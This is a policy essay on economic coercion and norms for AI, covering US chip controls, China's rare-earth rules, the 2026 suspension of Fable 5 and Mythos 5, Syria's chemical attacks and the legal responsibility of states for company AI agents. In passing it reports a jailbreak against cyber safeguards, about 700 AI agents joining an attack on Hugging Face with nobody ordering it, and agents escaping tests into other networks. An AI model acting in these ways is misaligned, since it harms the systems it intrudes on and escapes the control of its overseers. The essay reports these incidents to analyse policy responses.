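On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American and reports are filed every month.

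The controls have hurt Chinese developers, but less than a complete cutoff would. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to almost nothing within a few years, partly because the Chinese government told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. Chinese companies have also put more effort into their own chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that American officials seem to have reopened H200 sales partly to slow that effort. Using a chokepoint gives rivals a reason to build a way around it, so a government may hold back to protect its future influence.

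The November rule also has a panopticon effect. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, which should give American officials a better view of who rents advanced computing around the world.

These controls are mostly denial rather than coercion. A coercer offers to stop if the target gives in, but the United States wants China not to have Blackwell chips and has not named anything China could do to get them. Bargaining has still influenced the policy, since a 25 percent duty does not make a chip less dangerous in a rival's hands. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

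The United States comes closer to coercion in its treatment of third countries. Under the November rule, it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, and those countries can avoid the penalty by changing their policies.

### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of them essential for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Relying on China for these metals is closer to ordinary dependence on a dominant supplier than to dependence on a network like SWIFT, but it still gives China a chokepoint.

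China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after President Biden tightened the chip controls. In April 2025, during a tariff war with President Trump, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 October it announced a rule that in effect copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign company would need China's permission to export a product from a third country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. The rule also barred licences for military users.

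Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States made a parallel concession by delaying a rule that would have extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

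The licences introduced in April 2025 stayed in force. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row and then rose by 75 percent between September and October 2025. The recovery began before China suspended the October rules, so the suspension cannot have caused it.

China extended the truce in November 2026, but only briefly. The pause on the October rules now lasts until 10 January 2027. A separate pause on the ban on gallium and similar materials lasts until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser, of the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that China had extended a suspension but had not abolished its system of controls. China announced the second extension eight days after the United States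 tightened its chip rules, which suggests that it did not want to end the truce over them.

The October rules look much more like coercion than the chip controls do, because China suspended them in exchange for concessions. Chinese officials could reply that the rules were meant to protect national security from foreign arms makers, and the exclusion of military users partly supports this. The rules could serve both purposes, since a licensing system introduced for security can become a bargaining tool once the other side offers something for its suspension.

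The truce is also the best example of economic restraint. Neither government gave up the right to cut the other off, but each saw that the other could retaliate effectively. This restraint resembles deterrence more than a norm, and it might not survive if the United States found other sources of rare earths or if China learned to make its own advanced chips.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

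The clearest case involving AI models themselves began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

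CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no immediate way to tell Americans from foreigners. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, once Anthropic agreed to several security commitments. Customers began to regain access the next day.

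There is little evidence that the United States was coercing other countries. It demanded nothing of any foreign government, and its order treated allies and rivals alike.

The stated reason was national security. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the demonstration it saw revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the government had given no details in its letter. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had information they did not share.

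Banning foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Officials may have turned to export controls because that was the legal power they had. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, and the government may have had no equally quick way to recall a model from Americans. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe models.

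A less charitable explanation is that the government was pressuring Anthropic. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Even if the order was meant as pressure, it would not count as coercion between states, because the target was an American company.

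The order therefore looks mainly like a security measure. It deliberately cut off service to foreigners, while Americans lost service by accident because of how it was implemented. The United States used AI power without coercing anyone, much as a country can close a border without making a demand.

The cutoff could still worry foreign governments, because it showed that the United States could withdraw two leading models from the whole world within hours. In a later dispute, an ally might take this into account even if the American president never mentioned it. The ally also could not find out in advance when another cutoff might happen, because the November chip rule repealed the only standing American control on exports of trained models, which no administration had enforced. Another cutoff would probably come, like the first, in a letter to a company.

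### What the law says about economic coercion

International law has never clearly banned economic coercion. When governments drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, Brazil proposed that the ban on force in Article 2(4) cover economic measures too. The drafting committee rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2. Article 41 lists the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" among the measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order. The drafters evidently saw economic pressure as different from force, and sometimes as a substitute for it.

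Many developing countries still wanted a ban. In 1970 the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration without a vote. It says that no state may use "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. The wording resembles the rule that Brazil wanted, but the drafters put it under the duty not to intervene in other countries' affairs, which is separate from the ban on force. They also did not say which measures count as coercion, though nearly every sanction aims to change a policy that the target considers its own business.

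The International Court of Justice applied these principles in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986, where it also distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force. The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. The court said it was "unable to regard" these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It added that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue.

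The two countries had such a treaty, an agreement on friendship and commerce signed in 1956, and the court found that the embargo violated it. Nicaragua won on the embargo because of this specific promise, after the general principle had failed to help it. A country worried about losing access to AI models might get more protection from a clause in a trade agreement than from another UN declaration. But many trade agreements have an exception for national security. The main one in world trade law allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war or an international emergency.

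Nonbinding votes in the UN General Assembly show strong opposition to particular sanctions but much less agreement on a general rule against them. Every year since 1992, a large majority has called on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024, with one abstention, and 165 to 7 in October 2025, with 12 abstentions. A more general resolution in June 2025, which created an international day against "unilateral coercive measures", passed by only 116 to 51. EU members have regularly voted against the Cuban embargo, but they impose sanctions of their own and oppose resolutions that condemn sanctions in general.

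The norm against economic coercion is weak by Legro's measures. States cannot agree on what it forbids, they break it constantly, and most powerful states would reject a strict version.

### Why governments have not agreed on a limit

The first difficulty is that legitimate and coercive measures look alike. A government may require a licence for chips to keep them out of a rival's weapons, to protect a domestic industry or to put pressure on another government before a summit. The wording is the same in each case, and officials may have all three aims. The victim of a deliberate blackout knows that nobody had a right to cut its power, but a company that refuses to sell something has usually done nothing illegal.

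Most major powers use economic coercion, including some that condemn it. China supports UN resolutions against unilateral sanctions, but Lithuania accused it of blocking Lithuanian exports after a Taiwanese office opened in Vilnius in 2021. Russia complains about Western sanctions but has cut gas supplies to European countries. Almost every government wants to be able to use economic coercion, so a norm against it is hard to establish.

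Democratic leaders also want to keep the option of economic coercion because sanctions let them respond to an invasion or a massacre without sending soldiers. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson called the economic boycott a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that would remove the need for force. If a treaty banned economic pressure, a government facing aggression might have no response available between protest and war.

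### The case for leaving economic pressure unrestricted

The main argument against any limit on economic coercion is that it can take the place of military force. The sanctions on Iran partly support this argument, because the wish to end them helped bring Iran to an agreement on its nuclear programme without a war. Trade restrictions are also easier to reverse than missile strikes. The United States and China suspended several of theirs in 2025 within weeks of announcing them.

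A second argument against a general ban on cutting off trade is especially strong for AI. Such a ban could require a country to sell advanced chips or models to a rival that planned to use them against it. No government would accept that, and it is hard to see why one should. A company that discovered its model was being used for espionage could also be unable to close the account without starting an international dispute.

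Sanctions can also help provoke war, which weakens the argument that they prevent it. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japanese leaders expected to run out of fuel, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The embargo was one of several causes of the war, and it gave Japan a reason to fight before its reserves were gone. A state that believed its future depended on advanced AI might react similarly to being cut off from chips completely.

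Sanctions can also kill people. In 2025 Francisco Rodríguez and two co-authors estimated in The Lancet Global Health that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year. Such estimates are uncertain because countries under sanctions often also have violent or incompetent governments. But even a much lower figure would make it hard to call sanctions simply peaceful.

These objections justify limits on some kinds of economic pressure, such as cutting off medicine or the software that hospitals run on, but not a general ban.

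### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has tried to distinguish economic coercion from ordinary trade policy by the purpose of the measure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Anti-Coercion Instrument after China's dispute with Lithuania, and the law took effect in December 2023. It defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to interfere with the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or one of its members.

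1. The Commission examines the case, either on its own initiative or because a member state has asked it to. It normally has up to four months.
2. The Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether coercion has taken place. At least 15 of the 27 countries must agree, and they must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
3. The EU asks the foreign government to stop and tries to settle the dispute by negotiation. TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la “bazuca” de la UE* notes that this stage has no time limit.
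4. If talks fail, the Commission can introduce countermeasures, such as tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. They must be proportionate to the harm.
5. The EU withdraws the countermeasures when the coercion ends.

Purpose is usually hard to prove, as the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking showed, but it should be easier to prove with coercion because a coercer has to tell the victim what it wants. Trump made his demand openly in January 2026, when he announced an extra tariff of 10 percent on eight European countries, rising to 25 percent in June, until they agreed to the sale of Greenland. A careful government can still make its demand in private and blame the disruption to trade on customs inspections.

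The EU did not use the instrument over Greenland. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to, but most member states were sceptical, according to El Nuevo Día's *Qué es el “instrumento anticoerción” de la UE y cómo funciona* (2026). Trump dropped the tariff threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO. In the spring of 2025, the EU had also considered using the instrument against American tariffs but decided not to. As of January 2026 the EU had never used it, and there is no sign that it has since.

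The Commission has said the instrument works best if nobody ever has to use it. That is how deterrence is meant to work, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If the instrument goes unused, it may have deterred other countries, or they may have concluded that the EU will never use it. The US threats over Greenland point to the second explanation, because they came when the law had been in force for two years. *Measured response*, an ECFR study written before the law existed, warned that an instrument without credible countermeasures could bring more risks than benefits.

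Some specialists blame the second step. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* argues that because a majority of governments must first accuse a foreign power, political hesitation stops the process before anyone discusses countermeasures. It proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that member states keep control of the response. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) think the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the will to use it. France and Germany want a faster measure against the weaponization of trade, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026).

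Speed would matter in a dispute over AI. The EU's instrument takes at least six months to activate, while the suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end long before the EU was ready to respond.

The EU's definition would also miss much of what has happened so far. European customers lost access to Fable 5, but the United States had asked nothing of their governments. China's October 2025 rules applied to European companies too, though the dispute was with Washington. The American chip controls would probably also fall outside the definition, unless the United States used them to demand something from a European country. Members of the US Senate have proposed doing that, in a bill to make allies such as the Netherlands match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. A threat of trade penalties against the Netherlands for refusing would fit the definition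 well.

Defining coercion by its effects would catch more of these cases, but it would also catch sanctions that the EU itself wants to impose. A rule about notice might be more practical. The United States gave foreign data centres 90 days to apply for a licence under its November rule, but Anthropic's customers got no warning. Governments could promise a minimum notice period before cutting off an AI service that foreign hospitals or power companies already use. Customers would know immediately if a government broke the promise, and nobody would have to prove the government's motives. The promise would need an exception for real emergencies, and the US government would certainly have claimed an emergency in June 2026.

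## Responding when a limit is broken

Most breaches of a limit on AI would be harder to recognise than a sudden cutoff. A government has five tasks when it suspects a breach, and each can go wrong.

1. Establish the facts. The victim has to show that the forbidden act took place, but evidence decays and the accused may control the site.
2. Attribute the act. A government that names a culprit early may be mistaken. If it waits for proof, the moment to respond may pass, and the culprit's friends may block the inquiry.
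3. Decide whether anyone intended it. The victim may punish an accident as an attack or believe a false excuse.
4. Respond. A weak response may invite another breach, and a strong one may start a war.
5. Restate the limit. Governments need to explain which rule the act broke, or the next violator can claim that its own act is different.

The use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war tested governments on all five.

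### Obama's red line and the attack on Ghouta

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, he said that it would be a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used, and that this would change his "calculus". He did not specify a quantity, and he promised "enormous consequences" without naming any.

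The first recorded chemical attack came four months later, in the city of Homs, according to *Nowhere to Hide*, a 2019 study by Schneider and Lütkefend for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin. In June 2013 the US government concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and promised the rebels more support. It could argue that a few small attacks were not "a whole bunch".

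On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, and more than 1,400 by the American estimate. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. On 14 September the United States and Russia instead agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

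Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in October 2013. The last of its 1,300-tonne stockpile "ostensibly" left the country in June 2014, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Chemical Weapons are Not Quite Cricket*. Air strikes could hardly have destroyed as much. But the deal relied on Syria's own declaration of what it held, and it did not cover the country's chlorine.

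### How chlorine blurred the line

The treaty allows countries to own chlorine because they need it to purify water. But it bans the use of any chemical as a weapon, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* explains. Dropping chlorine on a town was therefore as illegal as dropping sarin, but harder to recognise. The chlorine bombs were adapted from the explosive "barrel bombs" that the same helicopters dropped, and the symptoms could resemble those of other injuries. Chlorine is also much less lethal than sarin, so an attack was less likely to make international headlines.

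Starting in April 2014, Syrian helicopters carried out at least 43 chlorine attacks in three months on villages along a highway in Hama province. Other governments left the matter to investigators. Schneider and Lütkefend counted at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria by 2018, about 90 percent of them after the Ghouta attack. They attributed 98 percent of all the attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State. GPPi later raised the total to 349.

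At least 89 percent of the 336 attacks used chlorine. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 injured people. That averages less than one recorded death per attack, and few of the attacks therefore looked serious enough to justify a war.

Most AI models, like chlorine and unlike sarin, have ordinary uses. If a country destroyed its specialised cyberweapons under an agreement, it would still have commercial coding assistants, which the GTG-1002 group used for espionage.

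### How long it took to assign blame

A joint inquiry by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, blamed Syria in October 2017 for a sarin attack that April. Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal the next month. Another OPCW team confirmed in March 2019 that a chemical attack had taken place in the town of Douma, but it had no mandate to assign blame, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. By then, the OPCW's members had decided to create a new team to identify perpetrators. That team has issued five reports, the latest of which is OPCW (2026).

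| Place and date of attack | Date of report | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years, 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years, 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years, 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years, 3 months |

In the Kafr Zeita case, it took until January 2022 to establish that an attack had probably happened. The new team then reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use. The team establishes only facts, leaving member states to decide whether Syria broke the treaty and courts to decide who is guilty.

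Syria cooperated with the team only after President Assad had fled in December 2024. The European Union condemned the attack a week after the report, in a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS's *Syria* (2026)). A group of states also condemned it in the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026). The EU and these states restated the limit clearly, but the government that had broken it no longer existed.

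Governments that used force in response to chemical attacks in Syria did not wait for public inquiries to report. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the sarin attack of April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a week after the 2018 attack in Douma. The three governments relied on their own intelligence, which was fast, but Syria and Russia could dismiss it as biased. A slower public inquiry is still useful afterward because it can persuade countries that did not trust the original accusation.

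The investigators inferred intent from the kind of attack. Their coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks "of such a strategic nature" could only have followed orders from senior commanders, according to the Times of Israel. That inference is reasonable for an air force but would be unreliable for AI agents, since about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face without a commander.

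### Whether the norm survived

Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, thought that the Ghouta attack had reinforced it. He pointed out in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) that both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons, that the outcry was wide, and that Syria had joined the treaty banning them. Six years and many attacks later, he still concluded in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 2019) that the overall trend showed no erosion.

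On this view, a norm survives being broken if others treat the act as a violation. Price cites US Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, who defended the 2017 missile strike by saying that Assad was "normalizing the use of chemical weapons" because nobody had responded. Alex Simon, a Syria specialist, told the Carnegie Endowment that the 2018 strikes showed the taboo still had enough symbolic weight to trigger a response.

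Schneider and Lütkefend think the Syrian government gained from breaking the norm against chemical weapons. The chemical attack on Douma killed at least 43 people, and the town surrendered the next day. A resident involved in the negotiations said the opposition felt pressure to give in because people feared another attack and saw no international deterrent. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* adds that repeated use had reaffirmed the value of these weapons for terror and control.

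Schneider and Lütkefend also argue that Obama singled out chemical weapons partly to stay out of the war, while the Syrian government treated gas as one more way to terrorise civilians, like sieges and barrel bombs. *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, a book with the same title as Price's article, argues that applying the taboo made the crisis worse.

The norm seems to have held better against sarin than against chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend found no sarin attacks after the 2017 missile strike, but chlorine attacks continued for another year. They credit the 2018 strikes with ending the chlorine attacks too. This is possible, but by then the Syrian government had retaken the area around Damascus and had less need of gas. The United States also accused it of another chlorine attack in May 2019.

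Price is right that violators still felt they had to deny what they did. Russia also denied it when the United States accused it in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. But denials are easy to make, and the norm gave the people of Kafr Zeita almost no protection.

### The problem of responding in kind

The United States and its allies responded to poison gas attacks with conventional missiles and did not consider using gas themselves. The choice would be harder after a nuclear attack. Hahn and Scouras (2020), in *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*, report that participants in exercises about such an attack often split into two camps.

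One camp wants to avoid responding to a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons if at all possible. Nuclear retaliation might restore deterrence by showing that an attacker will suffer for what it did. But it would also show that a state that had condemned nuclear use found the weapons useful when it mattered, which might destroy the taboo. The other camp gives priority to deterrence, and thinks nuclear retaliation would remind everyone why these weapons are so horrifying.

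Hahn and Scouras doubt both arguments. They think an occasional violation might even sustain a norm, and they ask what further damage retaliation could do once somebody has broken the taboo. They list seven aims the United States would have after a North Korean attack and put restoring the taboo "last, and quite possibly least".

Schelling's point that the line rests on shared expectations suggests that answering a North Korean nuclear attack in kind could weaken the line further. Governments could still regard North Korea as an outlier if it alone had used nuclear weapons, but after an American nuclear reply they would have seen two very different states use them in the same war. Nobody can test this, however, and a president who had lost a city might reasonably care more about preventing the next attack.

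International law offers a partial solution in its rules on reprisals, acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state at war commits to make its enemy obey the law again. Hahn and Scouras list six conditions. A reprisal must respond to an earlier unlawful act, the violation must be serious, and other measures must have failed or be clearly hopeless. The reprisal must aim to restore compliance, not to punish, and it must be proportionate and spare prohibited targets such as the wounded and civilians, though the United States disputes a complete ban on reprisals against civilians. It need not be the same kind of act as the original breach.

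Responding in kind may make the forbidden act look normal, because it treats the act as acceptable for anyone with a good enough reason. Threatening to respond in kind may still protect a limit, as long as nobody has to carry out the threat. For example, fear of retaliation may have helped prevent gas attacks in Europe during the Second World War.

Suppose a rival uses AI agents to black out a city in peacetime. If the victim blacked out one of the rival's cities in return, it would harm civilians and break the declaration drafted earlier, which makes no exception for revenge. Other governments would also see that both countries considered blackouts acceptable. The victim could instead impose sanctions, bring criminal charges, publish the evidence or disable the servers used in the attack.

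Cutting off the rival's access to chips or models is another option, but it could make economic cutoffs more normal. The victim should therefore say which breach it is responding to and what would end the cutoff. If the original act was espionage, spying in return would do little harm, because there is no norm against espionage to protect.

### Public attribution of cyber operations

A response to a blackout would also depend on how soon the victim could name the attacker. Two Russian operations show how long this has taken.

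- The NotPetya malware began to spread on 27 June 2017. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but Britain and the United States did so only on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack.
- Hackers disabled the Viasat company's satellite modems on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later.

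Technical work explains only part of these delays. Officials also have to decide how much they can reveal about their intelligence and whether they want a public quarrel, and allies have to agree on a statement. The faster attribution in 2022 came when Western governments were already openly hostile to Russia and had little to lose by accusing it.

AI could shorten the investigation of an attack if the company running the model keeps good records and shares them. It could also lengthen the investigation, because an attacker can run a downloaded model on its own computers and leave no record with any company. A government could therefore publish its findings in stages, first that an attack happened, then how, and only later who was responsible. It could protect its networks and warn other countries at once, but hold back any response that would be unjust if the accusation proved wrong.

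### When a state answers for a company's AI

International law already applies to governments' use of AI, as Just Security points out. In 2022, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons stressed that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). It is harder to decide when a private company's act counts as an act of a state.

The usual starting point is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is not normally responsible for private conduct, but there are exceptions.

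- The company exercises public powers that the law has given it, as a firm that runs a prison might.
- The company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. Paying and arming the rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did.
- The state adopts the act as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not treat the seizure itself as an act of the Iranian state. It held Iran responsible once its leaders had endorsed the occupation and kept it going.

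None of these seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese ministry during the same test, the United States would probably not have been responsible, even if it bought OpenAI's services and regulated the company. It would be different if an American agency had ordered the operation, or if the president had praised it afterwards and kept the files.

A state also has its own duty, which the International Court of Justice set out in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, not to knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. The United States could therefore be at fault if it learned that an American company's agents were inside a Chinese network and did nothing to stop them. Because this duty depends largely on what a government knows, it gives governments a reason not to ask their companies too many questions. A domestic law requiring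 companies to report such incidents would remove the excuse of not knowing.

A state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders, and most lawyers would probably treat an AI agent run by the state's own army or intelligence service as a tool of those officials. But a state breaks some obligations only if it was careless, and there is little international law on how careful it must be with AI. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, observes that treating AI as a tool keeps responsibility simple only while AI obeys the limits people set.

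Victims may also be able to sue the company. Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任* reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and White House adviser David Sacks are among those who support holding AI companies legally liable for runaway systems. It adds that courts have hardly ruled on the question. A lawsuit might compensate victims, but it would come too late to calm a crisis between governments.

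### An act that nobody ordered

Space law offers a more generous model for accidents. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without the two governments having to argue about whether it had meant any harm.

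A similar rule for AI would make a government pay for damage caused by agents run from its territory, including those of private companies. The United States would be the hardest country to persuade because it would have the most to pay. The rule would also not cover harm that money cannot repair, such as the loss of military secrets.

Without such a rule, a victim can still judge an apparent accident by what the other government does next. An honest government would stop the agent, hand over records, offer to repair the damage and explain how it will prevent a repeat. It could start this process through the US–China incident channel. If the other government instead uses what the agent took, the victim can fairly treat the act as deliberate. The victim can also consider how often such accidents happen, since a first escape from a test may be bad luck, but by the fifth the government has evidently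 chosen to tolerate the risk.

The victim should respond to an accident firmly enough that nobody gains from passing off a deliberate breach as one. It could demand compensation and suspend the responsible company's access to its market, without retaliating against the company's home state. A government that had secretly ordered the intrusion would then lose at least some of what it hoped to gain.

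### One flagrant breach or many small ones

The attack on Ghouta nearly brought American air strikes within days, whereas the chlorine attacks of 2014 led to a fact-finding mission. A flagrant breach forces leaders to decide how to respond, and the main danger is that they act before they know enough. A small breach never forces that decision, and after many of them, an official who proposes a serious response has to explain why the government did so little about the earlier ones.

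As in the gray zone, the remedy is to judge the whole series of incidents together. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice considered whether several attacks on shipping, taken together, amounted to an armed attack. It decided they did not, but it did not rule out judging attacks this way. A government worried about AI intrusions could review all of them every six months, adding up the damage and checking whether the agents were reaching more sensitive systems.

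A government that responds only after repeated intrusions would still have to decide how many are too many, and a rival could stop just short of any number it announced. Small automatic penalties may work better. If the rival lost one export licence for each proven intrusion, for example, officials would not have to decide every time whether the intrusion justified a crisis. Such penalties would be too mild for an attack on a hospital, which should bring a serious response the first time.

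### Signs that a norm is eroding

Other governments can look for the following signs before a norm has failed completely.

- Governments redefine terms. A state that promised human control of its weapons might begin to count anyone who could in theory switch them off. New technology sometimes needs new definitions, but a definition that changes just after an embarrassing act is suspicious.
- Exceptions grow. A government might first cut off foreign hospitals' software in a real emergency, then during a trade dispute that it calls one.
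- Breaches go unprotested. Observers can count how many governments object and how long they take. The silence of third countries is especially telling, because a victim may have its own reasons to hide an attack.
- Violators stop denying what they did. Syria's denials were false, but they conceded that using chemical weapons was wrong. A government that admitted causing a blackout and defended it as a normal act of policy would do more damage to the norm than one that lied.
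- Other countries prepare to do the same. Armed forces might start to buy equipment and train for the forbidden act, as the German navy did with submarines, even while their diplomats continue to condemn it.
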